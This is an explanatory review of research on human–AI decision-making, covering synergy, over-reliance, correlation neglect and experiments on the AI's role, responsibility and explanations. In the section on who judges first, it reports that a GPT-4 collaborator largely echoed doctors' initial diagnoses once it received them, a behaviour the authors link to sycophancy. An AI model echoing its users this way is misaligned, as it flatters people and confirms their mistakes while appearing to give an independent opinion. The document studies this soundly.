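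Correcting 40% of wrong answers is not unusually poor. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If people corrected only 40% of a 95% accurate adviser's mistakes, they would have to accept almost all of its correct advice to match its accuracy.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad, but in medicine some are worse than others. If the doctor's six corrections were clots that the AI had missed, and the nine wrong overrides sent healthy patients for another scan, most patients would reasonably prefer to have the doctor involved. The rule also doesn't predict how *h* and *c* will change with a better system. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments by Dunning and colleagues in which people over-relied on highly capable systems and under-relied on weaker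 ones. Such people would reject fewer right answers from a better AI but also correct fewer of its errors, so their scores would move closer to the AI's.

### Where the room for synergy comes from

How much a doctor who scores 65 can add to an AI that scores 85 depends on how many cases they both get wrong. If the AI were right in every case that the doctor got right, the doctor could never correct it, and the best possible score would be 85. If they were never wrong on the same case, perfect choices between them would score 100. In the 100-case example, they share five errors, so the maximum is 95, which is almost exactly what one would expect if their errors were independent.

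A less accurate partner can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one. The doctor who scores 65 could in principle add ten correct cases to the AI's total, but a second doctor who scored 80 could add none if the AI also got all 80 of those cases right. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) list image classification, studied by Steyvers and colleagues (2022), among the tasks on which people have gained from AI recommendations, but they also stress how hard it is to do better than both the person and the AI.

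Errors tend to differ when the person and the AI have different information. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) gives the example of emergency care, where software might use health records to predict what a patient's treatment will require. The staff can see that the patient does not speak the local language and will need extra help, which the software cannot easily find out. But the staff cannot keep track of all the available resources. Schrills and Franke present their model as a design aid rather than a tested theory, and the example only illustrates how such a difference could arise.

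Combining information can sometimes achieve more than choosing between two answers. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease that doctors treat only when they are very confident of the diagnosis. The doctor's examination and the AI's analysis of past cases might each fall short of the required confidence but exceed it together. The doctor and the AI would both wrongly say no if asked separately. So the maximum of 95 in the 100-case example applies to choosing between answers, and a doctor who weighed the underlying evidence might also correct some of the five shared errors.

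Combining a person and an AI that make different errors helps little if nobody can tell which answer to believe. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which do not. If an AI often fails on blurred scans, a doctor can learn to doubt it on those scans. If its errors are random, the best policy is always to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the doctor or the AI.

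### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance can suggest the wrong remedy. By the older measure, the doctor accepted 60% of the AI's wrong answers and rejected only 11% of its right ones, which looks like over-reliance. Yet accepting every answer would have raised the score from 82 to 85. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points to the same contradiction in published experiments. People with an AI often scored below the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little, but researchers traced most of the lost performance to accepting wrong advice.

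Guo and colleagues compare people with an imaginary ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each source is right in such circumstances, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. The ideal decision-maker still makes mistakes because the available information is not always enough to determine the right answer.

Suppose 30 of the 40 disagreements in the example involve sharp scans and 10 involve blurred ones, and the AI is right on 27 of the sharp scans and 3 of the blurred ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the sharp scans and the doctor on the blurred ones, gets 27 + 7 = 34 of the disagreements right, and scores 89. That is a fairer standard for the doctor than 95, which would require knowing which sharp scans the AI got wrong and which blurred ones it got right.

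The doctor scored 82, seven points below the ideal decision-maker's 89. The doctor followed the AI in only 25 disagreements, while the ideal decision-maker followed it in 30. An ideal decision-maker limited to following the AI 25 times would do so only on sharp scans and score 85 on average. The four points between 89 and 85 are what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too rarely or too often. The remaining three points are discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Telling the doctor how accurate the AI is overall might reduce the reliance loss, but reducing the discrimination loss would require help in recognising the scans on which the AI tends to fail.

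Guo and colleagues applied the distinction to three earlier experiments, and it changed how they interpreted some of the results. Bansal and colleagues had given people questions from the US law-school admission test and advice from an AI of similar ability. The pairs achieved synergy, but explanations did not improve their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues agreed that people accepted too much advice but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. No explanation could have produced much synergy there, so the lack of synergy is weak evidence about whether explanations help. In the third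 experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no.

The ideal decision-maker is hard to estimate when every case is different, as hotel reviews are. In their main calculations, Guo and colleagues treated the patterns in the experimental data as if they were exactly true. This sets the standard too high and makes people's discrimination look worse than it is. They report reaching the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases, which gives a lower standard.

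### Counting the same evidence twice

The doctor in the example has some reason to be more confident when the AI agrees. The two agree in 60 cases and are right in 55 of them, or 92%. But if the AI had been right in every case that the doctor got right, they would have agreed in 80 cases and been right in 65 of them, or 81%, which is lower than the AI's overall accuracy. A doctor who took this agreement for an independent second opinion would become more confident without good reason, and might cancel a test that would have revealed a mistake. Treating overlapping information as independent is called correlation neglect.

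Amin and colleagues model the consequences mathematically. In their model, the value of an AI assistant depends on the information it adds to what the person already knows, which can be small even if the AI is very accurate. People also combine the AI's recommendations with their own knowledge imperfectly, which causes a loss. If this loss is greater than the value of the added information, people would do better without the AI, even though its recommendations are informative. This could not happen to an ideal decision-maker, who would give the recommendation no more weight than it deserved.

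A later paper from the same group, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which MIT announced on 30 November 2026, adds a measure of trust to the model and applies the model to data. The paper represents knowledge as a collection of clues, and overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who ignores overlap entirely multiplies the AI's evidence by a weight for how much they trust the AI, then adds the result to their own evidence. A weight of 1 means they take the AI's evidence at face value.

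Suppose a doctor has 20 equally informative clues and is right 76.0% of the time. The AI has ten clues, nine of which the doctor also has. A doctor who ignores the overlap counts those nine twice and the other 11 only once, so if the shared clues happen to mislead, they outweigh much of what only the doctor knows. Under Kong and colleagues' formulas, this doctor's accuracy falls by 0.7 percentage points, to 75.3%. An ideal decision-maker would reach 76.1%, because the AI's one new clue adds little.

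With 90% overlap and full trust, the pair beats both the doctor and the AI only if the AI has between about 80% and 107% as much evidence as the doctor. Below that range the doctor does better alone, and above it the AI does. With 50% overlap, the pair beats both for any AI with up to 162% as much evidence. Trusting the AI less can help when overlap is high, because it gives less weight to the evidence the doctor counts twice. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) reports that a pair can do worse than either of its members alone. In Kong and colleagues' theorem for people who ignore overlap completely, the pair can do worse than the better member but never worse than both.

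Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing a language model's response. In the 2,199 pairs of answers they analysed, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers who used GPT-4o scored 85.1%, below the model's own 88.4%, so this was augmentation without synergy, as in the 100-case example. Workers who used Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model, scored 79.5%, which was not significantly different from the model's own 78.7%.

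The data show no sign of harm from double counting. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight an ideal decision-maker would have given it. At that level of trust, the model predicts harm only when overlap exceeds about 86%, even for people who ignore overlap completely. Kong and colleagues estimated an overlap of 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. They could rule out that the workers ignored overlap completely, but the overlap was too small to measure how much of it the workers were aware of. Harm from double counting remains a prediction for settings where people and AI draw on much the same evidence, and multiple-choice questions answered by online workers were poorly suited to testing it.

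The workers under-relied on the stronger model, GPT-4o, following it in about 70% of disagreements. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the model's using the worker's stated confidence and the model's usual accuracy on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below the model alone. With Llama, a similar rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read the model's response and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only confidence and usual accuracy.

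## Experiments that change the AI's role

The online workers in ChatBench all used the AI in the same way. To find out whether the AI's role matters, an experimenter has to change only the role. Researchers have varied who judges the case first, who is responsible for the result, what status people give the AI, and how much it may do without asking. Their results cover trust, reliance and accuracy, and one of these often changed while the others did not.

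### Who judges first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, asked 70 US doctors to work through up to six written cases in an hour with help from a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. Twenty-seven used the AI for a first opinion, reading its suggested diagnoses and next steps before writing their own. The other 43 used it for a second opinion. They answered with their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference works, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the AI could also write a synthesis of the doctor's view and its own, showing where they agreed and disagreed and criticising each diagnosis.

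Accuracy averaged 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, against 75% with usual resources. These are percentages of the 19 marks available for each case, not of patients diagnosed correctly. Graders gave up to 15 marks for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, and only four for the final diagnosis and next steps. The 75% is the second-opinion doctors' own score before they saw the AI's analysis, not the score of a separate control group, so their improvement may come partly from looking at the case again.

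The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about ten points. On the four marks for the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did better by 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 16. This is some evidence for letting the AI go first, but the groups differed in more than order. The second-opinion doctors saw the synthesis immediately after the AI's analysis, while for the AI-first doctors it was optional. The time per case was similar, at about ten and a half minutes with the AI first and eleven and a half with it second.

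The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%, and neither group's score differed significantly from that. The trial therefore found augmentation in both orders but no synergy. Reliance can be measured only in the second-opinion group, because the other group didn't write down an answer before seeing the AI's analysis. After the second-opinion group read the analysis, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of these doctors gave the AI only the required input, yet all 14 changed part of an answer.

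When the AI answered second, it often repeated the doctor's answers. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it received both together. Everett and colleagues took 29 AI responses from each group and counted how often the AI's list of five diagnoses included all three that a doctor had initially written. When the AI had received the doctor's answers, this happened in 14 of the 29 responses (48%). When it had received only the case, its list included all three diagnoses from a doctor in the other group once (3%). The same comparison for next steps gave 52% and 24%. The researchers ran this check after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and they sampled only two of the six cases, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, though the gap for diagnoses is too large to put down to chance.

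Because of this copying, the doctor may mistake the AI's list for an independent opinion and count their own judgement twice. Everett and colleagues link the copying to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on people's ratings can encourage. Software could avoid the problem by analysing the case before it receives the doctor's answers and withholding its result until the doctor has recorded their own. An AI that reads only mammograms is already independent in this way, because it never receives the radiologist's report.

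The order made little difference to the doctors' attitudes. In both groups, at least 95% said they would use the system in their daily work, and nearly all reported that its recommendations had raised their confidence. Doctors who used the system as a second opinion thanked it more often. But the doctors had volunteered for a study of AI, and the survey questions covered enjoyment, confidence and openness to AI, so the results are only indirect evidence about trust.

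In an earlier study, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used the same cases and marking scheme to test plain access to a chatbot. They gave 25 doctors ChatGPT, running GPT-4, alongside their usual resources, and another 25 only the usual resources. The median scores were 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it, and the estimated difference of two points had a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt that the researchers had carefully developed, had a median of 92%. Doctors with ChatGPT therefore scored little better than those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

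Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the design of the collaboration, because the AI alone scored about the same in both studies. That is plausible, since their procedure had every doctor submit the whole case and read a full analysis, while doctors in the earlier trial could use the chatbot as they liked. But neither study randomly assigned doctors to the plain chatbot or the collaborative version. Everett and colleagues report that 32% of the earlier participants were first-time users of such tools, compared with 8% of their own.

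The two results may also differ less than they appear to. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the earlier trial's interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The 6.8-point gain from the AI's second opinion falls inside that interval. The earlier trial did not test why the chatbot helped so little. Doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and each problem would need a different remedy.

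### Who is responsible

A hospital can also change who is responsible for the result while keeping the order in which the doctor and the AI assess a case. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, recruited 105 licensed doctors through a Chinese online platform and randomly assigned them to four groups. Nine failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group. Every doctor diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, rated their confidence, and then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the doctor could revise theirs. In every group, the AI was therefore a second reader and the doctor made the final decision.

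Doctors in three of the groups first read a statement on how far they and the AI's developers were each responsible. One group had full responsibility, and another shared it equally with the developers. In the "dynamic" group, the software reminded doctors of their accountability when they disagreed with the AI. The control group read no statement.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) | Agreement with the AI and revisions |
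|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 59.2% | 0.150 | Lower |
| **Full** | 59.6% | 0.193 | Lower |
| **Equal** | 49.6% | 0.383 | Higher |
| **Dynamic** | 71.7% | 0.040 | Higher |

The dynamic group's accuracy was 12.5 points above the control group's (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or a little more than one extra correct diagnosis in ten cases. The equal group's accuracy was 9.6 points below the control group's, but the interval ran from −19.9 to 0.7, so this difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that doctors who shared responsibility equally were much worse than the control group at judging how likely they were to be right.

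The equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, with no significant difference between the two. Yet their final accuracy differed by 22 points, though all four groups had started with similar accuracy. The dynamic group probably made better choices about when to revise. Liu and Wu do not report GPT-5.2's own accuracy on the ten cases, so their results cannot show how much over-reliance contributed to the equal group's errors.

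One explanation for the equal group's results is that people take less care when they share responsibility. Liu and Wu consider this possible but did not measure how responsible the doctors felt. The dynamic group's success has at least two possible explanations. The doctors may have checked more carefully because they felt accountable, or because something interrupted them when a disagreement arose. A fifth group that received a neutral reminder to look again would have helped distinguish these explanations.

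Telling doctors that they had full responsibility made almost no difference compared with the control group. Doctors usually assume that they are responsible for their diagnoses, so this may not have been new to them. They also could not be sued over an online exercise. Even so, the result suggests that hospitals cannot rely on a line in a policy document to make doctors check an AI more carefully. The group with equal responsibility reported a lower mental load and a more effective collaboration, so doctors' own impressions would not have revealed the problem with that arrangement. Liu and Wu asked about trust only before the exercise, so the trial shows how responsibility affected accuracy, confidence and reliance, but not trust.

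### The AI's standing with people

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) studied how people behave when they think a teammate is an AI by disguising a person as one. Teams of three steered a spacecraft through shrinking rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. Ten teams had three human beginners. Another 12 had two beginners and "Alice", whom a video introduced as a state-of-the-art AI. Alice was an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer.

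The teams with Alice passed fewer rings than the all-human teams, even though an expert controlled their speed. They did about as well on easy rings but worse on harder ones. People who flew with Alice also pressed their controls more often and talked less. Their trust in Alice rose with each session, and by the third they rated Alice's helpfulness and leadership about as highly as the all-human teams rated the person in that role. However, the all-human teams still performed clearly better in the third session.

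The teams with Alice may have performed worse for reasons other than the word "AI", because they differed from the all-human teams in several ways. The all-human teams flew in the first phase of the experiment and Alice's teams in the second, and the paper describes no random assignment between them. Alice was always the same expert, working at a desktop screen, while the all-human teams had a beginner with a headset in that seat. Three beginners who learn together may coordinate better than two beginners with an expert who has fixed habits. The final analysis also left out 13 of the 23 all-human teams, mostly because of technical faults, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. Qin and colleagues partly blame the AI's limited ability to adapt to people, but that explanation doesn't fit well because Alice was a person. A fairer test would use the same experimenter throughout and tell half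 the teams that Alice was human.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studied the person who receives the advice, whose position is like a patient's. Its 157 online participants played students planning a semester with a human adviser. In half the conditions, the adviser failed to notice that the student had picked an invalid course. Depending on the condition, the adviser then discovered the mistake by consulting a rule book, by asking an AI to check, or through an automatic warning from an AI that monitored the conversation. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

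Participants rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 100. Advisers who worked without AI averaged 85 when they made no mistake and 64 when they made one. Advisers who called on the AI themselves averaged 83 and 67. The average after a mistake was highest with automatic monitoring, at 73, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant, and the experiment could have missed small ones. Participants trusted the AI no more when it had caught a mistake than when there had been none to catch.

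Kim and colleagues measured trust and willingness to use the adviser again. They could not measure reliance, because they told all participants to follow the guidance. The AI was also right every time, and participants could not check its corrections, so they had little evidence for changing their opinion of it. A doctor whose AI corrects them in front of a patient might similarly lose the patient's trust without the AI gaining it. The correction would not necessarily cause the loss, since advisers who found their own mistakes lost at least as much trust. But a doctor who expects to lose trust has a reason to keep corrections out of the patient's sight.

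### Letting the AI act

An AI is closer to being an equal teammate when it can act before anyone has read its answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), by Gor, Sung and colleagues, studied how 23 experienced quiz players decided both whether to let an AI act unchecked and whether to accept advice they could read. The players competed in 24 matches with AI teammates chosen from a pool of 16. In one part of each match, an AI could buzz in and answer without permission. A right answer earned ten points, but after a wrong one the whole team was barred from the question and could lose five points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the match. In the other part, the players agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs and decided what to submit.

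Teams mainly muted AIs that had recently done badly. For example, one AI identified a figure in a work of art as Willy Wonka with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Gor and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the teams had muted nobody, and found that eight of the nine did better by muting. They gained 79% of the points that perfect foresight would have given them. Their timing was much worse, with only 9% of muting decisions coming at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, when an AI might already have lost the team points, and 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average.

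A muted AI still offered its answers in the other part of the match, so teams could stop it from acting on its own without losing its help. A hospital could similarly stop an AI from clearing mammograms automatically but still show its readings to radiologists.

When the players could read the AIs' answers, they achieved synergy. Their own first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI picked at random from their two was right 59.4% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, while someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time. This was partly because the question writers had tried to set problems on which people and AIs would fail in different places. The players also got better with practice at choosing the right AI when the two disagreed, going from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

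By Gor and colleagues' measures, the players rarely made poor use of the AIs' advice. When they had been right, they switched to an AI's wrong answer 1.7% of the time, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer. But when they were wrong and one AI gave the same wrong answer, they turned down correct advice 64.5% of the time. This makes the copying in Everett and colleagues' trial more worrying, since an AI that repeats its user's answer will also confirm the user's mistakes. However, the tournament was observational. Teams chose their AIs and decided when to mute them, so it cannot show that the freedom to mute caused their success.

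*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied how much control 248 online participants had over an AI agent, a system that can plan a task and carry it out with other software. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model, and handled six simulated tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit-card bill. It wrote a plan and then followed it step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each step, do both, or do neither.

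Giving people control did not change how much they said they trusted the agent, or make their trust more accurate. In all four groups, people's trust in a plan matched its quality only about half the time. For example, at least 90% of the participants who could not edit the flawed plan for arranging a television repair still trusted it. Plausible plans may have misled people, according to He and colleagues.

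The average effect on accuracy was small too. The agent completed 54% of tasks correctly without human involvement and 56% when people could change both the plan and the steps. But some individual tasks showed larger effects. The plan for two currency exchanges wrongly combined them into one step, and the agent never completed the task without help. When people could edit the plan, it succeeded 10% to 13% of the time. For a trip to Japan, the plan was good but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary, and success rose from 6% to 23% when people approved each step. For setting an alarm, the original plan was correct, and success fell from 95% without involvement to 75% when people could edit only the plan. Involvement also raised people's mental workload.

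These results fit the break-even rule for overrides, because involvement helped where the agent made errors and hurt where its plan was already right. The quiz players probably did better because they were experts and soon learned whether each buzz had been right, whereas participants in the study by He and colleagues came from the general public and saw each task only once. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but it would be risky to assume that people will supervise an AI well just because they can approve its actions.

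### Trust and equal standing

Trust does not clearly rise or fall in these experiments as the AI's role becomes more equal to the human's. People who gave up control over an agent's plan and actions trusted the agent about as much as people who kept control, and an AI that corrected a human expert earned no extra trust. Trust in Alice did rise, but Alice had the same role in every session, so familiarity probably caused the increase.

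The AI's role may instead change what people base their trust on. A doctor who reads an AI's opinion can examine the reasons for each diagnosis. Someone who lets an AI act unseen has to judge it by its record, as the quiz players did when they muted AIs that had recently done badly. This interpretation rests heavily on one observational study of a game, in which the record was short and easy to see. A doctor would often wait weeks to learn whether an AI had been right, and might never find out.

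None of the studies cited here tests both orders against a rule that combines two separate judgements, the arrangement closest to equal partnership in breast screening. None gives people the same advice on a decision and tells half of them that it came from a person, and none gives an AI an equal vote on a real patient's diagnosis. The most useful missing experiment might divide responsibility in different ways and then measure trust. In Liu and Wu's trial, doctors who shared responsibility equally found the work easier and the collaboration better, but they were worse at knowing when they were right. If sharing responsibility also increased their trust in the AI, that trust would be a poor guide to whether the arrangement was safe.

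## Experiments on explanations and stated confidence

AI advisers with the same role can differ in what they show the person along with a recommendation. For example, an adviser that suggests a blood clot in the lung can give only the diagnosis or add supporting information in one of several forms.

| Form | What the doctor might see with the suggestion "blood clot" |
|---|---|
| **Highlighted features** | Marks on the two details that most influenced the answer, a fast heartbeat and a recent operation |
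| **Similar past cases** | Three earlier patients with nearly the same test results, all of whom had clots |
| **Confidence score** | "83% confident" |
| **Written rationale** | A paragraph arguing that the pain, the breathlessness and the operation together point to a clot |
| **Cited sources** | Links to a clinical guideline and two studies |

A confidence score indicates how likely an answer is to be right but does not give a reason, so it is not strictly an explanation. Designers offer it for the same purpose as an explanation, though, and many experiments compare the two.

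Researchers originally hoped that explanations would let people see when the AI was wrong. For example, a doctor would reject a diagnosis if the explanation showed that the software had based it on a smudge at the edge of the scan. Early experiments seemed encouraging because people who received advice with explanations made better decisions than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the experiments they reviewed, the AI alone did better than people using its advice. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with explained advice, while the AI scored 87.0%. People could have matched the AI by accepting all its answers, so their improvement was no evidence that they could tell when it was wrong.

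### Explanations that made wrong advice more convincing

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Online workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered the 20 law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Participants learned the right answer after every item and earned a bonus for high scores.

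Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for reviews and a short written argument for the law-school questions. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. The difference between the last two scores was not significant. The other tasks also showed synergy in every group that had the AI's help and no significant gain from explanations.

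These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a rise of one percentage point on those would cancel a fall of about five points on the other eight. Explanations can therefore make people considerably worse at catching the AI's errors with little change in their overall accuracy.

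Participants who received a wrong answer to a law-school question also received a competent argument for it. One of the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at about the same length. Highlighting can also make a wrong answer look well supported, because a review that begins with praise and ends in disappointment contains real praise for the software to highlight.

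On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these errors and learned to rely on the AI less. The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both verdicts when the AI's confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. Highlights chosen by a person were no better for accuracy, but on the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score.

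Explanations may protect clinicians no better than they protect online workers. Jabbour and colleagues reported in 2023 that image explanations did not protect clinicians from the errors of a biased model. Those errors follow a pattern that people could in principle learn, so the result is discouraging for the use of explanations as a safeguard.

Later experiments have not always found that explanations increase over-reliance. Neither Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment nor *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a clear change in how often people resisted wrong advice. Explanations often fail to make people better at catching mistakes, which was the reason for offering them, but we can't conclude that they generally make people more gullible.

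### When checking is easier than deciding

One reply is that these experiments used explanations that were not worth checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit. If evaluating the AI's argument about a passage means rereading the whole passage, people might as well answer the question unaided, and those who want to save effort will accept the AI's answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

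Across five studies, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits from a maze connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, and people got more answers right. Solving a maze that large takes a long search, but checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall takes much less effort.

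The form of the explanation also mattered. When the software gave the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people over-relied about as much as they did with no explanation, and more than they did with the highlighted path. When the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people used this version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance. This suggests that people over-rely partly because they choose to save effort, which a busy doctor has more reason to do.

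The mazes were a favourable test because every wrong answer came with a fault that anyone could see. An AI adviser in a hospital, by contrast, could list only true facts about a patient and still make the wrong diagnosis. Fok and Weld (2023) build a general theory on this difference in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps people do better than either they or the AI would alone only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

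Two of their examples use highlighted text. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the software highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia saying he was born in Ulm, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. If the question is whether a film review is positive, and the software highlights the reviewer's delight at the special effects, the reader still can't confirm the answer, because the rest of the review might call the film terrible, as it does in their example. Since highlighting helps the reader check the answer in one case and not in the other, asking whether it works in general is not very useful.

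By this theory, an explanation also does not have to describe how the AI reached its answer. A path through a maze is just as easy to check if the software found the exit by another method and drew the path afterwards. Fok and Weld accept that a faithful account of the AI's reasoning helps engineers find faults in a model, but they doubt that it helps a person much with a single decision.

The theory fits a chest scan well. If the software marks a clot, a radiologist can check that spot, but if it finds none, the radiologist has to search the whole scan to be sure. Fok and Weld note the same limitation in mazes, since a path that crosses a wall does not prove that no valid path exists. Explanations therefore help doctors least with missed disease, which is often the more dangerous mistake. For a prediction, such as whether a defendant will be re-arrested, nobody can verify the answer at the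 time, however good the explanation.

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these, and all five showed synergy. In the other 24, they judged that it did not, and none showed synergy that explanations had clearly caused. This split may be too neat, because they classified the explanations when the results were already known, and knowing that an explanation worked may have made it easier to call it verifiable. One of the five is a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, which Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed among the experiments in which the AI alone did better. The theory is still a good guide to designing explanations, but the table supports it less strongly than the maze experiments, which directly varied how easy the answer was to check.

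### The transparency paradox

An explanation may affect people in other ways if they cannot verify the answer. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 online participants to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much features of the car had contributed to the AI's estimate. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its input so that it was wrong half the time. Participants did not learn the right answers during the task.

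On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the AI's advice reduced their score by 0.4 correct answers out of 12. To find out what effect explanations had, Matschak and colleagues asked participants how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. They then estimated how these attitudes were related to switching.

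Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. Once the analysis accounted for these attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with fewer such switches. Transparency therefore appears to help people resist bad advice while also encouraging attitudes that make them accept it.

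Matschak and colleagues put the direct link between transparency and harmful switches at −0.255 on a standardised scale. The link through perceived competence is 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211, and the link through responsibility is 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217. Adding the three links gives 0.173, so greater transparency went with a slight overall increase in harmful switches.

The evidence for the paradox is weaker than it looks from these figures. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations. Participants reported their attitudes in a survey after the task, so people who had switched often may have justified it by rating the AI as more competent. The correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance with 200 people.

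Matschak and colleagues also conclude that transparency increases reliance without making people better at recognising when to rely on the AI, because competence and responsibility were clearly linked to harmful switches but not to helpful ones. Yet the total link between transparency and helpful switches was 0.174, almost the same as for harmful ones. Their data show most clearly that people who found the AI transparent changed their minds more often in both directions. The link between responsibility and harmful switches does fit Liu and Wu's results for doctors who shared responsibility equally.

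### When an explanation causes distrust

An explanation can also make people trust the AI less, most obviously by exposing a bad reason. Fok and Weld give the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer and explains the diagnosis by highlighting a flaw in the image outside the lung. A doctor ought to be suspicious of this explanation, but the patient might still have cancer, and then rejecting the diagnosis because of the bad explanation would be a mistake.

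How much a doctor should distrust an AI's answer when its reason looks bad depends on how often right answers also come with bad reasons. Suppose an AI is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and its reason looks bad for 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A doctor who rejected every answer with a bad reason would reject six wrong answers and eight or nine right ones, and so would make more errors than by accepting them all. If reasons looked bad for only 2% of the right answers, the doctor would reject six wrong answers and about two right ones, a gain of about four correct decisions.

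Under the break-even rule for overrides, a bad reason from this AI justifies rejecting its answer only if such reasons are more than 5.7 times as common with wrong answers as with right ones. A weaker warning sign can still justify a second look at the scan, because a second look does much less harm than a wrong diagnosis, so distrust justifies checking the answer far more often than rejecting it outright.

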